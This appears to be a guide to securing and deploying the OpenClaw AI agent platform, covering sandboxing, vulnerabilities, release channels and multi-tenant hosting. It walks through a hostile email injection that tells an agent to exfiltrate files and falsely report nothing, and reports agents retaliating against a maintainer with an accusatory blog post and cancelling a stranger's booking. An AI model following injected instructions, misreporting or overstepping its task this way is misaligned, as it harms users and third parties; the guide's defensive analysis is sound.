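When an operator turns on the sandbox, OpenClaw uses Docker unless configured otherwise. Docker runs programs in containers, which have their own files and network settings. Commands and file operations move into the container, while the Gateway stays on the host. By default, the container has no network connection, its system files are read-only, and the agent sees a separate workspace instead of the user's own files. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, which describes the software shortly before 2.0, warns that the sandbox is not a perfect boundary but says it substantially limits the damage.

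The operator first has to install Docker and build OpenClaw's sandbox image. People who have the source code can run `scripts/sandbox-setup.sh`. The npm package leaves this script out, so people who installed OpenClaw that way have to copy a `docker build` command from the documentation. They can then add this to `openclaw.json`:

```json5
{
  agents: {
    defaults: {
      sandbox: {
        mode: "all",
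        scope: "session",
        workspaceAccess: "none",
      },
    },
  },
}
```

The `mode` setting, which can be `off`, `non-main` or `all`, determines which sessions run in the sandbox. A minimal example in the May 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* uses `non-main`, which leaves each agent's main session on the host. Group chats have their own sessions, so they run in the sandbox. But direct messages usually go to the main session, so when someone messages the agent on Telegram, it would still run commands on the host. For most people who want a sandbox, `all` is the better choice.

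The `scope` setting determines how many containers there are. By default, each agent has one container, so a file left by one conversation may still be there in the next. With `session`, every conversation gets its own container, and with `shared`, all sandboxed sessions use the same one. The last setting, `workspaceAccess`, can give the agent access to its normal workspace, either read-only (`ro`) or with permission to change files (`rw`).

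A sandboxed session can also reach only the sessions it started, even if the rest of the Gateway uses the wide default. But an unsandboxed agent elsewhere on the Gateway can still read the sandboxed session's transcript.

#### What stays outside the container

The Gateway process stays on the host, with its credentials and its connections to messaging services, so a plugin running in the Gateway can still send a message or use an account, whatever the container's network settings. Operators can also approve an "elevated" mode that runs commands outside the sandbox. Anyone who turns on the sandbox should check that only agents that need this permission have it.

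The agent can also reach any folder that the operator connects to the container. By default, OpenClaw blocks some dangerous paths, including system folders, Docker's control socket and common locations for passwords and keys, such as `~/.ssh`. It also checks whether a path leads to one of these through a link. But the agent can still change files in any folder that the operator connects with write access, such as a folder of tax returns.

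#### What the sandbox costs in convenience

The sandbox stops many ordinary jobs from working until the operator adjusts it. It has no network connection by default, so the agent cannot download a package or fetch a file from the command line. The default image also lacks Node.js, which many skills need. OpenClaw offers a larger image with Node and other common tools, but the operator has to build that too.

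Commands in the container do not receive the host's environment variables, so a skill that expects an API key in one of them will fail. The operator can pass the key to the container explicitly, but anyone with access to Docker on that computer can then read it. During sandboxed turns, Codex users lose Codex's native code execution, their own tool servers and some plugins unless they set up an experimental alternative. On Ubuntu, Codex may also fail to start a shell inside the container until an administrator changes a security profile.

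Before loosening a restriction, operators can run `openclaw sandbox explain` to see which setting is blocking the agent. Building an image with the tools a job needs is safer than giving the container unrestricted internet access, which a manipulated agent could use to send data out. After changing the settings, operators can run `openclaw sandbox recreate --all` to replace the old containers.

OpenClaw can also run the tools on another machine over SSH, or in a sandbox that a program called OpenShell manages. With SSH, OpenClaw copies the workspace to the other machine once and doesn't copy changes back. This separates the work from the user's computer more thoroughly than Docker does, but the agent may be able to reach whatever is on the other machine.

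### One hostile email in three set-ups

The parent's agent checks an inbox every afternoon for messages from the school. Suppose a stranger fakes the school's address and sends an email about a trip. Near the end, the stranger asks the agent to find private documents on the laptop, send them to an outside address and tell the parent there is nothing to report.

The email reaches the model in all three set-ups, because reading email is the agent's job. Version 2.0 marks text from many outside sources as untrusted before the model sees it, which may help the model ignore the email's instructions. But OpenClaw acknowledges that hostile text can still influence the model, so this example assumes that the model follows them.

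With the default settings, the agent can run commands on the laptop without asking, search the parent's files, send what it finds over the internet, and read the other conversations on the Gateway. If its mail account allows sending, it can also forward the inbox. It could schedule a job to repeat the search tomorrow. The parent sees only a Telegram message saying that the school has sent nothing today.

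In the second set-up, the parent creates a separate agent for the inbox and removes every tool it doesn't need. Its sign-in lets it read mail but not send it, and it can message the parent on Telegram. It cannot run commands, open files, browse the web or schedule jobs, and its session visibility is `self`. The request in the email now fails because the agent cannot find the documents or send them to anyone but the parent.

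The `self` setting also stops this weak agent from following instructions in the email to ask a stronger agent for help, unless the parent has listed the stronger agent under `send`. But if the parent later asks the main agent to search old conversations for the school trip, the main agent, which has all its tools, may still find the hostile email in the inbox agent's transcript. Narrowing the main agent's visibility as well prevents this.

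The third set-up keeps the original agent and its tools but turns on the sandbox for every session, without network or workspace access. The agent can still run commands, but only in a separate workspace that doesn't contain the parent's documents. The mail plugin remains outside the container, so the agent may still forward private emails if its account allows it.

| What the email attempts | Default settings | Restricted tools | Sandbox only |
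|---|---|---|---|
| Search the parent's files | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Send data out with a command | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Read unrelated conversations | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Forward the inbox | Succeeds if the account can send | Fails | Succeeds if the account can send |
| Give the parent a false report | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

For this job, removing tools protects the parent better than the sandbox and takes less work. The sandbox is more useful for an agent that has to run commands, such as one that writes code. Neither prevents the false report, because the agent needs to read the email and message the parent to do its job. The parent can reduce this risk by asking the agent to list the sender and subject of every email from the school, which makes a missing one easier to notice. The parent should still check the inbox before relying on the agent for anything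 important.

### Published flaws

Most of the well-documented flaws in OpenClaw date from its first months, long before 2.0. With one of the best known, CVE-2026-25253, clicking a malicious link could give an attacker the token that controls Gateway. NVD's *CVE-2026-28485* describes a more basic mistake in which part of the browser control did not require authentication, so other programs on the computer or attackers on the local network could use the agent's browser.

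Several other flaws let people with limited access gain more. OSV's *GHSA-8mh7-phf8-xgfm* (2026) describes one that let read-only clients obtain secrets. People whose Discord tokens might have leaked had to replace them. OSV's *OpenClaw's mutating internal ACP chat commands missed operator.admin scope enforcement* covers chat commands that skipped the administrator check. GCVE (2026) lists a flaw that gave ordinary operators administrator rights when they signed in through a trusted proxy.

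| Flaw | What it allowed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25253 | Taking over a Gateway after its user clicked a link | 2026.1.29 |
| CVE-2026-28485 | Using the agent's browser without signing in | 2026.2.12 |
| CVE-2026-26326 (GHSA-8mh7-phf8-xgfm) | Obtaining secrets with read-only access | 2026.2.14 |
| GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65 | Reading other people's transcripts on a shared agent | 2026.2.15 |
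| GHSA-3w6x-gv34-mqpf | Using some administrator commands without the right to | 2026.3.22 |
| CVE-2026-41404 | Gaining administrator rights through a sign-in proxy | 2026.3.31 |

Version 2.0 includes these fixes. But three of the six concern the boundary between ordinary and administrator access, which the new roles and permission modes depend on. This supports OpenClaw's advice not to rely on roles for protection against hostile users.

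More security problems have emerged since August. Version 2026.8.2 updated an image library to fix vulnerabilities in image decoding, which matter for software that accepts pictures from strangers. The OpenClaw project warned at the time that its optional LanceDB memory plugin could still install an older, vulnerable copy of the library, although the plugin's normal functions do not load the affected part. Version 2026.8.2 also fixed session permissions. Previously, moving a session to a cloud worker could loosen the limits on its tools, and changes to a session's permissions did not always reach work already in progress. Anyone who relies on the new permission modes should use 2026.8.2 or later.

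### Exposed Gateways, malicious skills and unwanted actions

A Gateway accepts connections only from its own computer by default, but many people have changed this setting. In February 2026, the security company SecurityScorecard counted more than 135,000 OpenClaw instances that anyone on the internet could reach, and published counts go as high as 155,000. Attackers could not necessarily break into all of these, since a reachable Gateway may still have a strong password and current software. The counts also predate 2.0, which refuses to install a network-facing Gateway without a secret.

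Attackers have used skills as well. Also in February, Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it examined on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for skills and plugins. A malicious skill doesn't need to exploit a flaw, because the agent or its user is supposed to follow the skill's instructions. Version 2.0 ties each security verdict to one publisher and one version, so a later malicious update can't inherit a clean result. When a skill comes from GitHub, ClawHub now requires the exact commit, so the skill's author can't replace the code after someone has checked it. Neither change helps if the original check missed the problem.

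Agents have also caused trouble without any attacker. Willison described a case from February in which an agent, apparently running on OpenClaw, proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. When the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the proposal, the agent published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. In the Australian gym booking case in August, an agent cancelled another person's place on a waiting list. The gym's site had a flaw, but the agent was using the site for the job its user had given it.

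A Docker sandbox would not have prevented either incident, because the agents needed access to a website to do their work and misused that access. The gym's customer could have required approval for any booking change, but would then have needed to read the request closely enough to notice whose booking it was.

### Application checks or operating-system isolation

Most of the protections in 2.0 are checks that OpenClaw's own code makes before it carries out an action. The main objection is that such checks are weaker than isolation by the operating system. OpenClaw is a large program that changes every day, and a single forgotten check can let an agent or an attacker through, as happened with the chat commands in March. If the agent runs under an account without access to the user's documents, a mistake in OpenClaw's code does not give it that access.

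In the August release, for example, OpenClaw checks whether a file path leads outside the permitted folder, and then opens the file. The project acknowledges that the path could change between these two steps. A container that has no access to folders outside the permitted one does not have this problem.

OpenClaw's *Policy as code* replies that OpenClaw at least enforces its rules in code instead of leaving them to the model's judgement. It notes that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Goose also use code to control approvals. It says OpenClaw goes further than most assistants that work across messaging apps, because its permission modes remove some tools entirely instead of asking the model not to use them.

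This is a good answer to the criticism that OpenClaw relies on polite instructions in a prompt, but it doesn't answer the objection about isolation. The project largely agrees with its critics on isolation. It describes command approvals as guardrails and recommends sandboxes and separate hosts for strong boundaries. They still disagree about defaults. OpenClaw leaves the sandbox off so that the agent is useful immediately, but users who know little about the risk are probably the least likely to turn it on.

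Operating-system isolation can keep an agent away from a folder, but it cannot block an unwanted email while allowing a wanted one through the same account. Only the application can detect that the agent is about to cancel a booking or write to a stranger, so checks are still needed there.

A separate computer is probably the simplest strong protection for a personal agent with broad powers. An old laptop with its own user account and mailbox, and no copies of private documents, limits what a mistake can affect while letting the agent keep most of its tools. Docker containers provide somewhat less separation because they share the core of the host's operating system, but they are much better than running every command in an account that holds personal files.

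## Choosing features and a release channel for production

Running OpenClaw on a separate computer limits the damage it can do but doesn't make it reliable. People who depend on it for daily work also have to decide which features to trust and how soon to install new versions. To help with these decisions, the project introduced a maturity scorecard and a release channel called extended-stable on 30 July 2026, a month before 2.0. The scorecard is a public list of OpenClaw's features that rates how ready each one is. Extended-stable is a monthly channel that adds only security and reliability fixes to an older version.

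Version 2.0 does not appear to have had its own readiness guide, so the existing scorecard was the closest thing users had. Rudolph mentions neither a guide nor the scorecard in the announcement.

### How OpenClaw rates its features

As of late November, OpenClaw's *Maturity scorecard* divides the software into 50 "surfaces", broad parts of the product such as Slack or the Control UI. These contain 280 smaller areas, each with its own features. Slack, for instance, has one area for setup and another for delivering messages.

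Every area has two scores out of 100, one for quality and one for completeness. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Maturity scorecard* defines quality as reliability and operational confidence. Completeness is how much of the intended workflow exists. The project says it bases the scores on outstanding GitHub issues, comparisons with similar services and human judgement, but *On the Road to LTS*, the post that introduced the scorecard, does not explain how much each counts.

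Each surface also has a level, which OpenClaw's *Maturity taxonomy* defines roughly as follows. The scores use most of the same names.

| Level | What users can expect | Matching scores |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | No supported way to use it yet | None |
| Experimental | Works only with caveats, special settings or steps meant for maintainers | 0–50 |
| Alpha | People can try it, but updates may break it | 50–70 |
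| Beta | The main workflow is usable, with known limits | 70–80 |
| Stable | Recommended for normal users | 80–95 |
| Clawesome | Polished and as good as the best comparable product | 95–100 |

A surface's level doesn't always match its scores. Discord is Stable, but its quality score of 73 is in the Beta range, so the quality score is worth checking even when the level looks reassuring.

The project also promises better maintenance for mature features. It says it will label bug reports about them, give those reports priority, and test the features end to end by running whole tasks as a user would. It aims for these tests to cover more than 90% of the features rated Stable or better.

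### The ratings in late November

Seven surfaces are Stable, 24 are Beta, 16 are Alpha, three are Experimental and none is Clawesome. OpenClaw as a whole scores 68%, which the project labels Alpha.

| Surface | Level | Quality | Completeness | Long-term support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | Stable | 83 | 90 | Partial |
| Gateway | Stable | 80 | 88 | Partial |
| iPhone and Android apps | Stable | 80 | 80 | None |
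| Discord | Stable | 73 | 87 | Partial |
| Control UI | Beta | 74 | 79 | None |
| Scheduled jobs and other automation | Beta | 72 | 79 | None |
| Telegram | Beta | 68 | 78 | Full |
| Slack | Beta | 66 | 78 | Full |
| WhatsApp | Beta | 66 | 78 | None |
| Containers and cloud workers | Beta | 67 | 71 | None |
| Local models | Alpha | 61 | 68 | None |
| Signal | Alpha | 59 | 66 | None |
| OpenClaw on Windows without WSL | Alpha | 58 | 66 | Partial |

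The last column shows how many of a surface's areas the project marks for long-term support (LTS). Slack has full support, while Discord has only partial support despite its higher score. According to Awesome Skills, which hosts a copy of the scoring instructions, OpenClaw derives LTS status from score thresholds but lets a person override the result.

Shared sessions have no rating of their own. The closest rated areas are roles and permissions, with 70 for quality and 72 for completeness, and the consistency of session history across apps, with 75 and 72. Neither has long-term support. Cloud workers share a row in the table with local containers, with scores of 67 and 71. OpenClaw notes that the cloud part is less mature, particularly in how it recovers from failures, so cloud workers alone would probably score lower.

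The settings that control the sandbox and the agent's tools score 68 and 79 and have long-term support, but the sandbox's container tooling, which scores 64 and 68, does not.

### How much the scorecard proves

The OpenClaw project rates itself, and both scores depend partly on people's judgement, so *OpenClaw Introduces Maturity Scorecard for AI Feature Selection*, from the analyst firm Futurum Group, is too generous in calling the scorecard's signals objective. OpenClaw also publishes no record of the decisions behind the current numbers, and the history beside each one reads "Unknown (not recorded)".

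Reviewers appear to have scored many features in batches. Slack, WhatsApp, iMessage, the Mac app and the connections to Google and OpenRouter all have exactly 66 for quality and 78 for completeness. Another 12 have a completeness score of 79, one point short of Stable. Someone probably decided these were Beta and then chose a number to match. A difference of two or three points between features therefore means very little.

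The scores also barely changed when 2.0 came out. In the 9 August edition of OpenClaw's *Maturity scorecard*, three weeks before the release, 45 of the 50 surfaces had the same two scores as in November, including the Control UI, with 74 and 79. The August scores may already have reflected some of the rebuilding, but it would be surprising if so large a release had left nearly everything exactly as good as before. The scores for the surface that includes sessions fell slightly, from 77 and 79 to 75 and 76, though OpenClaw also changed what that surface covers.

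The Windows app shows how scores can go out of date. In August its level was Planned, with scores of 19 and 21. By November OpenClaw was shipping the app and had raised its level to Beta, but the scores had not changed.

Test coverage is better evidence because it comes from automated tests, but it does not count towards the maturity score. Tests covered 133 of 2,002 features on 2 August and 424 of 2,028, about 21%, by 24 September. In the September run, 344 of the 430 checks passed, 28 failed, and the rest were blocked or skipped. OpenClaw has since regrouped its features and no longer counts that run, so November's scorecard lists coverage as "Unscored".

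Even the Stable surfaces were far from the 90% target in September. Tests covered 23 of the command line's 43 features, 6 of Discord's 39, and none of those listed under Linux hosts, Mac hosts, the iPhone app or the Android app. Those features may still have been tested, because OpenClaw separately tests Gateway installations and upgrades before a release. But the scorecard doesn't show that its Stable features meet the project's own standard.

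The low ratings are more convincing than the high ones, since a project has little reason to underrate its own work. If OpenClaw calls a feature Alpha, a company should probably believe it. A high rating is a reason to try the feature, but the company still has to test it.

No rating shows that a particular use is safe. The tool that runs commands scores 79 for quality, which means it is fairly reliable at running whatever command the model chooses, including one that deletes the wrong folder. An agent cancelled a stranger's place on a gym's waiting list even though every OpenClaw feature it used may have worked perfectly.

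### Four release channels

OpenClaw's *Release channels* recommends the stable release channel for most users. All four follow the same code at different distances:

| Release channel | What it provides | Who it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | The newest regular release | Most users |
| Beta | A candidate for the next regular release | People who want to test early |
| Extended-stable | An older version with later fixes | Gateway operators who want fewer changes |
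| Dev | The code as developers change it | Developers |

An older edition of OpenClaw's *Release channels* warns against running a production Gateway on the dev channel, which may contain unfinished features. The beta channel never offers a version older than stable, so beta users sometimes get the same version as stable users.

As of October, OpenClaw's *Release policy* requires a stable release to pass long-running tests, performance checks, and installation and upgrade tests on Linux, Windows and macOS. When a test fails, the person in charge of the release decides whether the fault is real or the test is unreliable. Developers may rerun an unreliable test at most twice, and a required test that still fails blocks the release.

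"Stable" refers to this testing, and a stable version can still differ a lot from the one before it. Version 2026.8.2, the first regular release after 2.0, contained 784 pull requests.

The version number shows the kind of release. Its last part is below 33 for regular releases and 33 or higher for extended-stable ones. An ending such as `-beta.1` marks a test version, while `-1` marks a correction to a regular release. OpenClaw never replaces a published version, so two machines with the same version number should be running the same code.

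### What extended-stable includes

The first extended-stable release, 2026.6.33, was the regular June release 2026.6.11 with security and reliability fixes from later versions. The next set of fixes for this line would be 2026.6.34. Despite its higher final number, 2026.6.33 has older features than 2026.7.1 and none of those added in July.

OpenClaw supports each line until it releases the next one, and for at least a month. If 2026.6.33 came out with the announcement on 30 July, its guaranteed support ended on 30 August, the day 2.0 was released. Support probably lasted a little longer, because the rules OpenClaw published in July did not allow the July line to start until an August version existed, and 2.0 was the first.

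This is a short period for what the project calls a "long-lived" release line. Ubuntu gives its long-term support versions five years of standard security updates. OpenClaw describes extended-stable only as a step towards official long-term support. A company that chooses extended-stable still has to move to a new line about once a month, but each line has had several weeks of fixes before the company installs it. The August line, for example, could start only after the first September release, which repaired many of the faults in the SQLite migration.

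Extended-stable covers the Gateway, the project's official npm plugins and, since some time after July, Docker images. It does not include the Mac, Windows, Linux or phone apps. The project doesn't publish extended-stable versions on ClawHub. OpenClaw never installs extended-stable updates automatically, but it can notify the operator when one is available.

The operator runs `openclaw update --channel extended-stable` to install the current extended-stable version and stay on that channel. Installing it with `npm install -g openclaw@extended-stable` does not save the channel choice for later updates. If OpenClaw cannot verify the package, it stops with an error instead of installing the newest regular release, according to OpenClaw's *Versioned state, guarded upgrades*.

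The regular release is at 2026.11.8 in early December, so the current extended-stable version is probably 2026.10.33 or a later October patch. The command `npm view openclaw@extended-stable version` shows the exact number without installing anything.

Someone who already runs a November version may be unable to switch immediately, because the October line is older and the updater blocks any version it can identify as unable to read the existing databases. It is easier to stay on 2026.11.8 and switch when the November line starts at 2026.11.33.

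### A small team makes its choice

Suppose the booking company where Ines and Viktor work wants an agent to read customer complaints in Slack every morning and prepare fixes for the developers to review. The company has a Linux server, and Ines looks after it. She starts with the features this job needs:

| Feature | What OpenClaw's ratings show | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway on a Linux server | Stable, quality 75 | Use it |
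| Slack | Beta, quality 66, full long-term support | Use it |
| Scheduled jobs | Beta, quality 79 | Use them, with a message even on quiet days |
| Codex | Beta, quality 79 | Leave it off |
| Docker sandbox | Quality 64 to 68 | Turn it on |
| Shared sessions | No rating | Use them, but keep important decisions in GitHub |
| Cloud workers | Beta, quality 67 | Leave them off for now |

The decisions about Codex and the sandbox go against the scores. The sandbox has one of the lower ratings in the table, but it is still better than no sandbox, because without one an agent that reads customers' messages would run commands directly on the server.

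Codex scores well by itself but loses some abilities when OpenClaw's sandbox is on. The scorecard doesn't show this conflict because it rates features separately. Ines can use an OpenAI model with OpenClaw's own agent instead.

The developers can put off using cloud workers because the server is powerful enough for one job each morning. Shared sessions are useful even without a rating, as long as losing one would be only a nuisance. If the developers record their decisions in a GitHub issue, they can start again from there after losing a session.

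The extended-stable release channel suits this team. Everyone uses Slack or the browser, so they don't need the apps it leaves out, and a broken morning job would hurt them more than waiting a month for new features. But they may also have to wait for fixes. For example, a team on the October line has November's protection for queued messages only if the developers added it to that line.

Extended-stable works only if Ines remembers to update. If nobody is likely to update every month, the regular stable channel is safer, because an old version without security fixes is worse than a new one with a few bugs.

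Ines can also run the regular stable release on a spare machine, where she will see most changes weeks before they reach the production server. The spare machine needs its own Slack bot, or two agents might answer the same customer. She also shouldn't copy the spare machine's newer databases back to the server.

### What to test before an update

September's test run gives Ines an idea of where to concentrate. OpenClaw's tests covered only 1 of 10 features for setting up Slack, 1 of 11 for roles and permissions, and 1 of 5 for the agent sandbox. Before each update, she should install the new version on a test machine and try the things her team depends on:

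1. Message the agent in Slack from an approved account and from one that isn't approved. Only the first should get an answer.
2. Run the morning job on a few old complaints, then run it again with an expired model sign-in and check that somebody notices the failure.
3. Ask the agent to read a file outside its sandbox and to download a web page from the command line. Both should fail.
4. Assign a session from one person to another, then check that a colleague with limited access still can't open a draft.
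5. Restart the Gateway while the agent is working and see what it finishes, repeats or forgets.
6. Restore the latest backup on the test machine, with its Slack connection and scheduled jobs turned off.

She should also look at the release's GitHub page, where OpenClaw publishes its test results and a report on the third-party code it uses. Some tests may have been skipped, and OpenClaw warns that a skipped test does not count as a pass.

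The report on outside code has become more important since the summer because known vulnerabilities in that code no longer block a release. In July they could, but under the October rules only known malware does. The developers fix vulnerabilities in the main code after publication, so a team on extended-stable has to wait for them to add the fix to that release line too.

If one of Ines's tests fails, she can usually keep the old version and wait for the next set of fixes. She can't wait indefinitely, because the fixes stop once OpenClaw retires her release line.

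## Deciding whether a company should adopt it

Ines's tests show whether OpenClaw can handle one morning job. Before the rest of the company relies on it, her managers will want to know who else uses it at work and whether it can keep each customer's data separate.

Companies can't buy support from the project itself. As of late November 2026, OpenClaw has no enterprise edition, paid tier or hosted service, and the foundation is funded by donations. Companies run the same software as private users, but with stricter settings.

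In September 2026, the foundation announced a separate project for companies. Lin's *OpenClaw Enterprise* (2026) describes a control plane (software for managing many agents from one place) with hard boundaries between tenants. A tenant is a person, team or customer whose data must be kept separate. OpenAI started the project and donated it to the foundation, which develops it with Red Hat and NVIDIA. It is free and has the same MIT licence as OpenClaw, according to Goodtech's *OpenClaw Enterprise* (2026). Lin considered it ready for internal pilots and expected version 1.0 before the end of the year.

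### Who uses it at work

Lin names two companies piloting OpenClaw Enterprise, OpenAI and Red Hat. OpenAI already runs OpenClaw agents with full access to its codebases. One of its engineers describes an internal agent called Androidclaw that finds the change behind a broken build, writes a fix and can merge it. But neither company is an ordinary customer. OpenAI funds the foundation and employs Steinberger. Red Hat became a sponsor in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*), and its staff promoted the OpenShell sandbox for OpenClaw agents at a conference in October (Hof, 2026, *Red Hat introduces sandbox for OpenClaw agents*).

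The United Nations University (UNU) is a more independent example. *Multi-User OpenClaw* describes a platform that UNU staff built around an earlier version of OpenClaw without changing OpenClaw's code. Each user gets a separate workspace with its own storage and secrets, and 93 automated tests check that users can't reach each other's data. With 300 to 400 registered users, UNU puts the infrastructure cost at under $450 a month, or at most $1.50 per user. Shutting down workspaces after 30 idle minutes keeps the cost low. The figure doesn't appear to include the university's own hardware for running models, the premium models that users pay for with their own keys, or the work of building the platform.

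The claim that Fortune 500 firms rely on OpenClaw is harder to support. Red Hat belongs to IBM, a Fortune 500 company, but a pilot at one subsidiary doesn't show that IBM relies on the software. OpenClaw also lists Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the foundation's donors and partners, but a company can donate to a project without depending on it. A buyer should ask which firms use OpenClaw, how many of their employees use it, and for what.

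ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026) reports that Vincent Koc, the foundation's chief architect, discussed "wooing the enterprise" in a November interview with The New Stack. The interview confirms that the foundation wants companies as users, but because Koc is an insider, it isn't evidence that companies have adopted the software.

### A separate cell for each tenant

People who don't trust each other need separate Gateways. The command `openclaw fleet` creates these as isolated copies called cells. It predates 2.0, since it was already in the documentation in July, but OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* still describes it as experimental.

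According to OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting*, a cell is a complete Gateway in a restricted container, with its own stored data, credentials, workspace, messaging accounts and access token. To create one for a client called Acme, the operator runs:

`openclaw fleet create acme`

The command starts the cell and prints its address and token. It shows the token only once, so the operator should save it immediately. The address works only on the host computer until the operator adds a proxy or a private network. Fleet works with Docker or Podman. The OpenClaw project has tested it on Linux and Mac hosts but not on Windows.

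Each cell has its own network, so one client's agent can't connect directly to another client's container. Cells can still reach the internet, so a manipulated agent could send its own client's data out unless the operator adds a firewall. Whoever administers the host can read the data and tokens in every cell, so clients who don't trust that administrator need separate machines run by someone else. For riskier work, the operator can use gVisor or Kata Containers, which put a stronger barrier between a container and the host.

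Fleet also never gives a cell access to the host's Docker, according to OpenClaw's description of the command. This protects the other cells, but it probably means that an agent inside a cell can't use the Docker sandbox. Its commands would then run in the same container as its Gateway and credentials. A hostile email to Acme's agent could expose everything Acme has stored there, though not other clients' data. The operator can reduce this risk by removing the agent's command tools or running them on another machine over SSH.

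#### What many cells cost

By default, a cell can use up to 2 GB of memory, two processor cores and 512 processes. Ten cells may therefore need up to 20 GB when they are all busy, but much less when most are idle. The software is free, and the larger cost is probably staff time, because every cell needs its own model credentials, messaging accounts, backups and updates.

Fleet updates one cell at a time. It replaces the container and waits about a minute for the new Gateway to answer. If it gets no answer, it restores the old container. An answer from the Gateway doesn't show that Slack or Telegram still works. The old container may be unable to read the databases if the new version has already migrated them, so the operator should back up the cell before each update. The backup has to include both `fleet/cells/` and `fleet/auth-profile-secrets/`, since the second folder holds the keys that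 encrypt the stored sign-ins.

Fleet manages cells on a single machine. It has no billing, no self-service page for clients and no way to share one Slack bot among several cells. OpenClaw Enterprise seems intended for organisations that need more than this. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Is Going Enterprise (RFC 27) + Redis Agent File System* (2026), a design proposal from August describes a central controller and a separate Gateway for each tenant, with support for thousands of users.

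### Roles and policy files

Within one Gateway, administrators can define named roles under `gateway.roles`. According to OpenClaw, a role controls whether someone can see other people's sessions, which agents they may use, and the maximum permissions they can have. There are eight permissions, called scopes. According to OpenClaw's *Operator scopes*, `read` covers viewing sessions and logs, `write` covers sending messages and using tools, and `admin` covers everything, including the configuration. Narrower scopes cover tasks such as approving commands or pairing devices.

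A role can only reduce the access someone already has. If Viktor's role allows `write` but his connection grants only `read`, he can only read. People without a valid role get the default role, which a company should set to no access. If nobody configures `gateway.roles`, OpenClaw applies no role limits.

Companies can also write a policy file, `policy.jsonc`, to set requirements for the configuration, such as a rule that nobody may enable Telegram. If someone enables it anyway, the next check reports the difference, but the file doesn't block any messages. OpenClaw says the Policy plugin neither enforces tool calls nor covers each agent's stored credentials. Permission modes, tool restrictions and the sandbox do the actual blocking.

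Policy files therefore help an auditor check whether a Gateway still meets the company's rules, but they don't replace those controls. Scripts that use `openclaw agent exec` need particular care because the command runs with its own settings, which turn the sandbox off and allow all commands on the host. A company's Gateway could pass every policy check while a nightly script runs without the sandbox.

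### How it compares with Hermes Agent and NanoClaw

Hermes Agent and NanoClaw are open source under the MIT licence. Hermes Agent comes from Nous Research, a venture-funded company, and Gavriel Cohen started NanoClaw as a smaller alternative to OpenClaw.

| | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent | NanoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | TypeScript program, installed with npm | Python program that can import an existing OpenClaw setup | Free code, with paid managed services available |
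| Isolation | Several kinds of sandbox, off by default | Command approvals, plus optional containers and remote machines | Designed to isolate agents at the operating-system level |
| Team use | Roles and shared sessions on one Gateway | Equal trust for everyone approved on a messaging service, or separate profiles | One assistant for each worker |
| Upkeep | Four release channels with fixed versions | Updates follow the newest code by default | Much less code to review |
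| Income | Donations | Investors and subscriptions of $20 to $200 a month | Investors and managed services |

Much of the Hermes column comes from OpenClaw's own comparison with its rival, based on the code as of 27 August. The two projects have different priorities, so a comparison built around OpenClaw's strengths will tend to favour it. Nous Research's *Security* describes eight layers of defence in Hermes, including approved senders, human review of dangerous commands, limits on writing files, and containers. This sounds much like OpenClaw's list. The clearer difference is in team use, where OpenClaw has personal roles and Hermes largely doesn't.

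OpenClaw's comparison lists some advantages of Hermes, which sends no usage data when people host it themselves and can hold email conversations directly, while OpenClaw treats incoming email as a trigger for automation. OpenClaw has published 647 security advisories and Hermes's own repository has none, but OpenClaw warns against reading much into the difference. The counts reflect how each project reports flaws, so they don't mean that Hermes has none.

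Setup is probably not a reason to choose either OpenClaw or Hermes over the other. Firecrawl, a company that sells web tools for agents, found that Hermes offers six places to run commands and is advertised as able to run on a $5 server. The `hermes claw migrate` command also makes it fairly easy to try OpenClaw first and switch to Hermes later.

NanoClaw began as a criticism of OpenClaw. According to The New Stack's *NanoClaw's answer to OpenClaw is minimal code, maximum isolation*, Cohen was running an AI marketing agency and became worried after finding one of his own outdated packages among OpenClaw's dependencies. He also objected to how much WhatsApp data OpenClaw stored and to the lack of operating-system isolation between agents. Cohen has a commercial interest, since VentureBeat's *NanoClaw's creators are turning the secure open source AI agent harness* reports that his company,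 NanoCo AI, sells services around NanoClaw. His criticisms also predate 2.0. Franzen (2026) concludes in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* that OpenClaw can now largely provide the isolation NanoClaw's supporters wanted, but not necessarily by default.

OpenClaw is the strongest candidate for colleagues who want to work in the same sessions. If employees each need a private assistant and don't plan to share work, NanoClaw's design is a closer match. A company that chooses NanoClaw for security should still test the isolation on its own machines, as it should with the other two.

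### A ten-person team that shares everything

Suppose ten developers already have access to the same code, customer database and Slack workspace. They need one Gateway, preferably on a dedicated server. Separate Gateways would make it harder to share sessions and would protect very little, because each developer can open the same data without the agent.

All ten people can share one Gateway if they are all allowed to see everything the agent can reach. If the agent also handles salaries, which only the manager should see, the manager needs a second Gateway for that work, not just a private session on the first.

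The settings that OpenClaw recommends for a hardened installation suit this team with a few additions:

- Everyone signs in under their own name through Tailscale or a similar service. Two people are administrators, so that one can go on holiday, and the other eight have a role with `write` access.
- All sessions run in the sandbox, with read-only access to the agent's workspace unless the job requires changes.
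- New sessions use Guarded or Workspace mode. The team also restricts commands for the whole installation, to cover sessions without a mode.
- The configuration refers to passwords and keys stored elsewhere, and `openclaw secrets audit --check` runs whenever someone changes it.
- `openclaw security audit --deep` runs on a schedule and alerts an administrator to new findings.
- The Gateway sends its activity records to the company's logging system, since OpenClaw's own audit records can be searched for only 30 days.

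The main remaining risk is that the agent may read a hostile web page at one developer's request and misuse access that the other nine rely on. Administrators can change anyone's scheduled jobs, so two administrators are probably enough. When someone leaves, the team has to remove their devices and role, and replace any key they could have read through the agent.

This team has a good case for trying OpenClaw if one of the ten is willing to maintain it. Without that person, the team may save time but could easily end up with an unpatched server that has access to the customer database.

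### An agency with five clients

Suppose a marketing agency wants an agent for each of five clients, some of whom compete with each other. It needs six cells, one for each client and one for its own work. At the default limits, the cells can together use up to 12 GB of memory and 12 processor cores, so a single mid-sized server should be enough unless they are all busy at once.

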